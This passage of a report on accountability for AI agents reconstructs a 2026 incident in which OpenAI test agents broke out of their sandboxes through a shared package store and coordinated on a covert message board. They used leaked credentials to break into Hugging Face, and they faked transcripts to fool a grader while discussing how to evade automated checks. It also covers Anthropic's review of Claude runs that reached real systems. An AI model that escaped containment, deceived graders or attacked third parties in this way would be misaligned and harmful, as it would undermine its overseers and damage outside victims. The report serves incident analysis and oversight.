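Even where the duties apply, keeping logs for six months may not be enough for a recall. Suppose a callback listener starts giving false results in January and nobody notices until September. A deployer that keeps logs only for the legal minimum would have deleted those from January and February, and could not tell which decisions from those months relied on the faulty listener.

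### Who answers under each set of rules

| Rules | Who answers | Does the agent have an identity of its own? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE pilot | The AI company | No | A condition of the role |
| NIST's project | The user or organisation that operates the agent | Yes | None, guidance still in preparation |
| Singapore principles | Developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, each for its own part | Yes | None |
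| EU AI Act | The provider and the deployer | Not required as such, though the logs must make the system's operation traceable | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 |

None of these approaches makes the agent answerable, because an agent cannot pay damages or lose a licence. NIST and the Singapore contributors want the record to identify the agent so that a person or organisation can answer for it, while the CVE pilot makes the company answerable without recording the agent.

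### Is it enough to name the organisation?

Holding only the organisation to account has advantages. A company outlasts its models, so the Program doesn't have to update its rules each time a model changes. A company can also correct an entry, answer a maintainer's questions and lose its status if it does the job badly. And if it has to validate every finding before publication, it can't excuse a false one by saying the model wrote it. Naming the agent could weaken this responsibility if companies began to blame the agent for mistakes.

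Congress has considered a proposal to write the CVE Program into law, and Cerkovnik warned that the result can be too restrictive when legislators "overdefine" how to do something. She gave the AI pilot as an example of a change that needs room to develop. She was talking about boards and admission procedures, but a list of required model details could go out of date just as quickly.

A company's overall record can look good even when one of its agents is unreliable, and so can the average for anonymous findings. The dashboard's 94.2% combines the findings of several Claude models. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the reviewed findings came from a model that was right 97% of the time and 10% came from another that was right 69% of the time. The combined rate would be 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 69% = 94.2%, the published figure, even though nearly a third of the second model's findings would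 be wrong.

A recall would work only if the company had recorded which model produced each entry, and the pilot doesn't require that. Without that record, defenders would have to doubt all the company's entries or none of them, and the Program could suspend the company but not the agent. So the case for holding only the organisation accountable depends on whether it can tell its agents apart.

The Program could require this without asking companies to publish trade secrets. Each entry might carry a label such as "configuration 14", which the company would change whenever it changed the model, prompts or tools. These labels would be enough for error rates and recalls, but they would not reveal whether two companies were using the same underlying model, so matching reports from both might not be independent.

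## Case report: reconstructing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test, ExploitGym, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent's assigned job, much like val-2's, was to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called the flag, as proof. Hundreds of agents instead worked together on an intrusion that nobody had asked for. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, have published accounts of the attack, which makes it a good test of after-action reconstruction.

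### The intrusion and its discovery

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The agents were not supposed to contact one another or the internet, but they could all install software from the same internal package store. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents found ways to leave messages in the store and to reach the internet through it. They then collected Hugging Face users' credentials that had leaked onto public pages. They used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and to download four private code repositories.

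| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the package store fails, responders find that agents had gained administrator control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt store |
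| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems until it shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to agents' activity inside its own systems |
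| 20 July | The two companies compare records and connect the incidents |

### The records METR received

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy's 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. METR also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but it could not search OpenAI's systems or run the model behind most of the attack.

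The first transcripts METR saw left out most of the activity. OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR found authors for only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI put the transcripts' coverage at roughly 30%.

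After METR reported this gap, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it chose with a simple text search for the board's location. METR already had some of them. METR repeated the check with 100 new messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. It concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support "well over", because tracing 99 of 100 messages is consistent with a true share of about 95%. Some transcripts also have gaps, so METR estimates that they record a little over 90% of the activity.

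### Matching actions to agents

OpenAI had given many of its research workloads one shared credential for the package store, so nobody could tell from a login which agent had made it. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads in early July, but the changes it lists do not include giving each agent its own. On 8 July, one agent noted in its reasoning that it could browse the store without logging in.

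METR therefore had to trace each message by searching the transcripts for the command that had created it. The agents named themselves, often after their tasks, and METR was unsure at first whether each name belonged to just one agent. It also mistook "PHASEONE" for a project stage before learning that it was part of an agent's name. With the fuller set of transcripts, METR could trace almost any message to its author and found that the names were usually consistent.

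Working out when things happened was also difficult, because the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times in between. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, a large error for an attack that went from one worker to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

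METR could also trace some of the delegation between agents. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to it. These assignments originated with an agent, and no person approved them. The last human instruction was the ExploitGym task, which told each agent to use only one specified flaw.

### How METR counted 1,200 and 700 agents

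METR reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. This is consistent with the number of transcripts (1,196) that contained the board's location and the prefix agents used for messages. Finding that text requires little judgement, so this is the more reliable of METR's two main figures.

An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read every transcript and flagged about 700 agents as having joined the attack. It included agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly supported the attack, for example by looking for leaked credentials, so some of the 700 may never have touched Hugging Face's servers. METR gives no error rate for this classification.

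The two totals imply that about 58% of the agents on the board joined. METR also reports that over 90% joined, counting only the 533 agents that were active at the time and had already used the board for at least four hours.

METR's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol is a weakness because the same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. One described a deceptive code submission without making clear that it was malicious, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

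METR could not realistically read everything by hand, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and the AI analysis alone used about $400,000 of credits. It checked what it could, but it had to accept much of the model's analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled it. Repeating the main counts with another developer's model would have been a useful check, although different models make some of the same mistakes.

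### How METR inferred the motive

Many agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw could not be used to reach the flag. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags. Instead, they looked for ways to deceive the grader and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

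METR had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers labeled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as aiming to help other agents. When the classifiers had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

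METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader, while OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR had no time to check the classifications closely and says the two goals were often hard to separate. The counts, 97 and 89 of 100 agents, are much better evidence that both goals were common than that one was the main goal.

The agents' actions provide some support that doesn't depend on their stated reasons. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in any of OpenAI's testing. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents therefore probably turned to the board because their tasks were impossible, though this does not explain why they chose Hugging Face.

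The transcripts also show that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did so. Agents frequently discussed how to evade automated checks but rarely how to evade people. METR warns that its search could have missed a few clearer cases of deception.

METR does not know why many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and anything that happened after 13 July.

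### Fake entries and the agents' own signatures

The agents aimed to produce transcripts that showed a proper exploit even when there had been none. Some found a way to make a transcript display one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small tests and easy to recognise, but METR acknowledges that it could have missed better fakes. It found no case of an agent successfully changing an earlier entry.

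OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But the transcripts OpenAI gave METR contain faked output. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than these transcripts. METR's report does not address the difference because METR had not seen OpenAI's report before both were published on 26 August.

If val-2 could fake a server's responses in the same way, its signed evidence record would contain the fake responses. This is another reason to keep a separate callback listener.

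Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had by then gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages, and it thinks later changes are unlikely, but it had no transcripts from 19 July. If OpenAI had stored a hash of the board somewhere else each day, METR could have checked the copy for changes.

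The agents also had trouble with identity. On 13 July, one of them accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action it had not intended. Others then began signing important messages. By the end of the day, 19 names had public keys and agents had sent 429 signed messages. The signatures showed which messages came from the holder of the same key, but nothing tied a key to a registered agent. A decentralised identifier without a credential has the same limitation. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

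### What Hugging Face could tell

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before either company had connected the attack with OpenAI. AI triage had helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had refused the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

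From these records, Hugging Face could reconstruct much of what the attacker had done, which credentials it had used, and that it was an automated system using many short-lived sandboxes. Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the attack, but suggested it was either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. The disclosure gives no sign that the company suspected a developer's own test.

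The agents used tokens belonging to Hugging Face's users and later took credentials from the company's own services. They also sent requests through a sandbox that belonged to another company's customer. A log of activity under those tokens and credentials would show a real user or an internal service instead of the agents, just as pay-03's log would show the engineer if val-2 had borrowed the engineer's account.

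The companies made the connection by comparing details, which a criminal operator would not have offered to do. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had kept in an outside storage account, and it contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Its own records therefore contained a clue to the operator, although OpenAI's report does not say when anyone at Hugging Face noticed it.

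Later accounts of the attack are less independent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's longer postmortem, and METR relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details. The accounts still differ in places. According to METR, the agent that found leaked Hugging Face credentials posted two working ones, while OpenAI counts 14.

### Which measures would have helped

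| Measure | What it would have added | Where it would have fallen short |
|---|---|---|
| A separate credential for each agent at the package store | Authors' names in the store's log, and a way to cut off one agent | Agents later obtained the key that signs administrator credentials |
| A log that agents could not reach, with a time for every action | A reliable order of events and protection against later edits | It would also have preserved output that was already fake |
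| User tokens that work only with a private key | Leaked tokens would have been useless alone | Agents also exploited flaws and took Hugging Face's own credentials |
| A signature from OpenAI on its agents' outgoing requests | Hugging Face could have identified the operator immediately | Agents used other people's accounts and machines, so their requests would not have carried it |
| A named owner with a duty to stop the test | Somebody to answer for the decision to continue in June | The owner would have had to understand what the alert meant |

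With separate credentials for each agent, METR would have needed much less text matching, at least for the days before agents gained administrator access. Separate credentials probably would not have stopped agents from posting to the message board, since posting required only the permissions an agent needed to install software.

Agents obtained the signing key on 13 July. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key material in the store and used it to create new administrator credentials. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, but removing accounts does not stop someone with the key from creating new credentials. The company would also have to replace the key and reject everything signed with the old one.

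More logging might not have changed the decision in June. The responders had already linked the alert to agents using the store as a message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still had not grasped the alert's significance. OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and estimates, with hindsight, that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

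### Anthropic's review of its evaluation runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All the incidents happened in tests run with Irregular, an outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

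According to its later assessment, Anthropic selected transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet and had AI agents search them so that it could disclose any incidents quickly. The selection missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR. They contained one more incident, in which an early Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January 2026. The earliest incident in the July account was from April.

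Both reconstructions therefore began with incomplete records, and work with METR helped expose the gaps. The missing transcripts were intact but outside the search, so hashing every transcript would not have helped. Anthropic could have reduced the risk of missing them by starting from network logs, which record the connections that runs made.

Anthropic's incidents also show why an evidence record should include the prompt. The prompts help explain why Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise, whereas many of OpenAI's agents had written that Hugging Face was out of bounds. An auditor would need to know about this difference to judge how far the test's set-up was at fault, but a network log would show an agent attacking an outside company in both cases.

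### Limits of the case and its legal consequences

The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can impersonate one another, fake parts of their own records and produce more records than investigators can read, but not how often this happens. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, but a list of known incidents doesn't give a rate either. The case also can't show that separate credentials or a named owner would have prevented the attack, because nobody can rerun it with those measures in place.

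The conditions for reconstruction were also unusually good. One company ran all the agents, kept records of their reasoning and let outsiders read them. A victim of an unknown attacker would be unlikely to learn more than Hugging Face knew on 16 July. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but says that its wish to keep companies cooperating influenced some decisions about wording.

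California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The number of agents probably matters less to that claim than what OpenAI's staff knew on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. Because METR's scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, most of the published evidence about what staff knew on those dates comes from OpenAI.

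The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, even a complete reconstruction that identifies the responsible company might not lead to a penalty under the Act.
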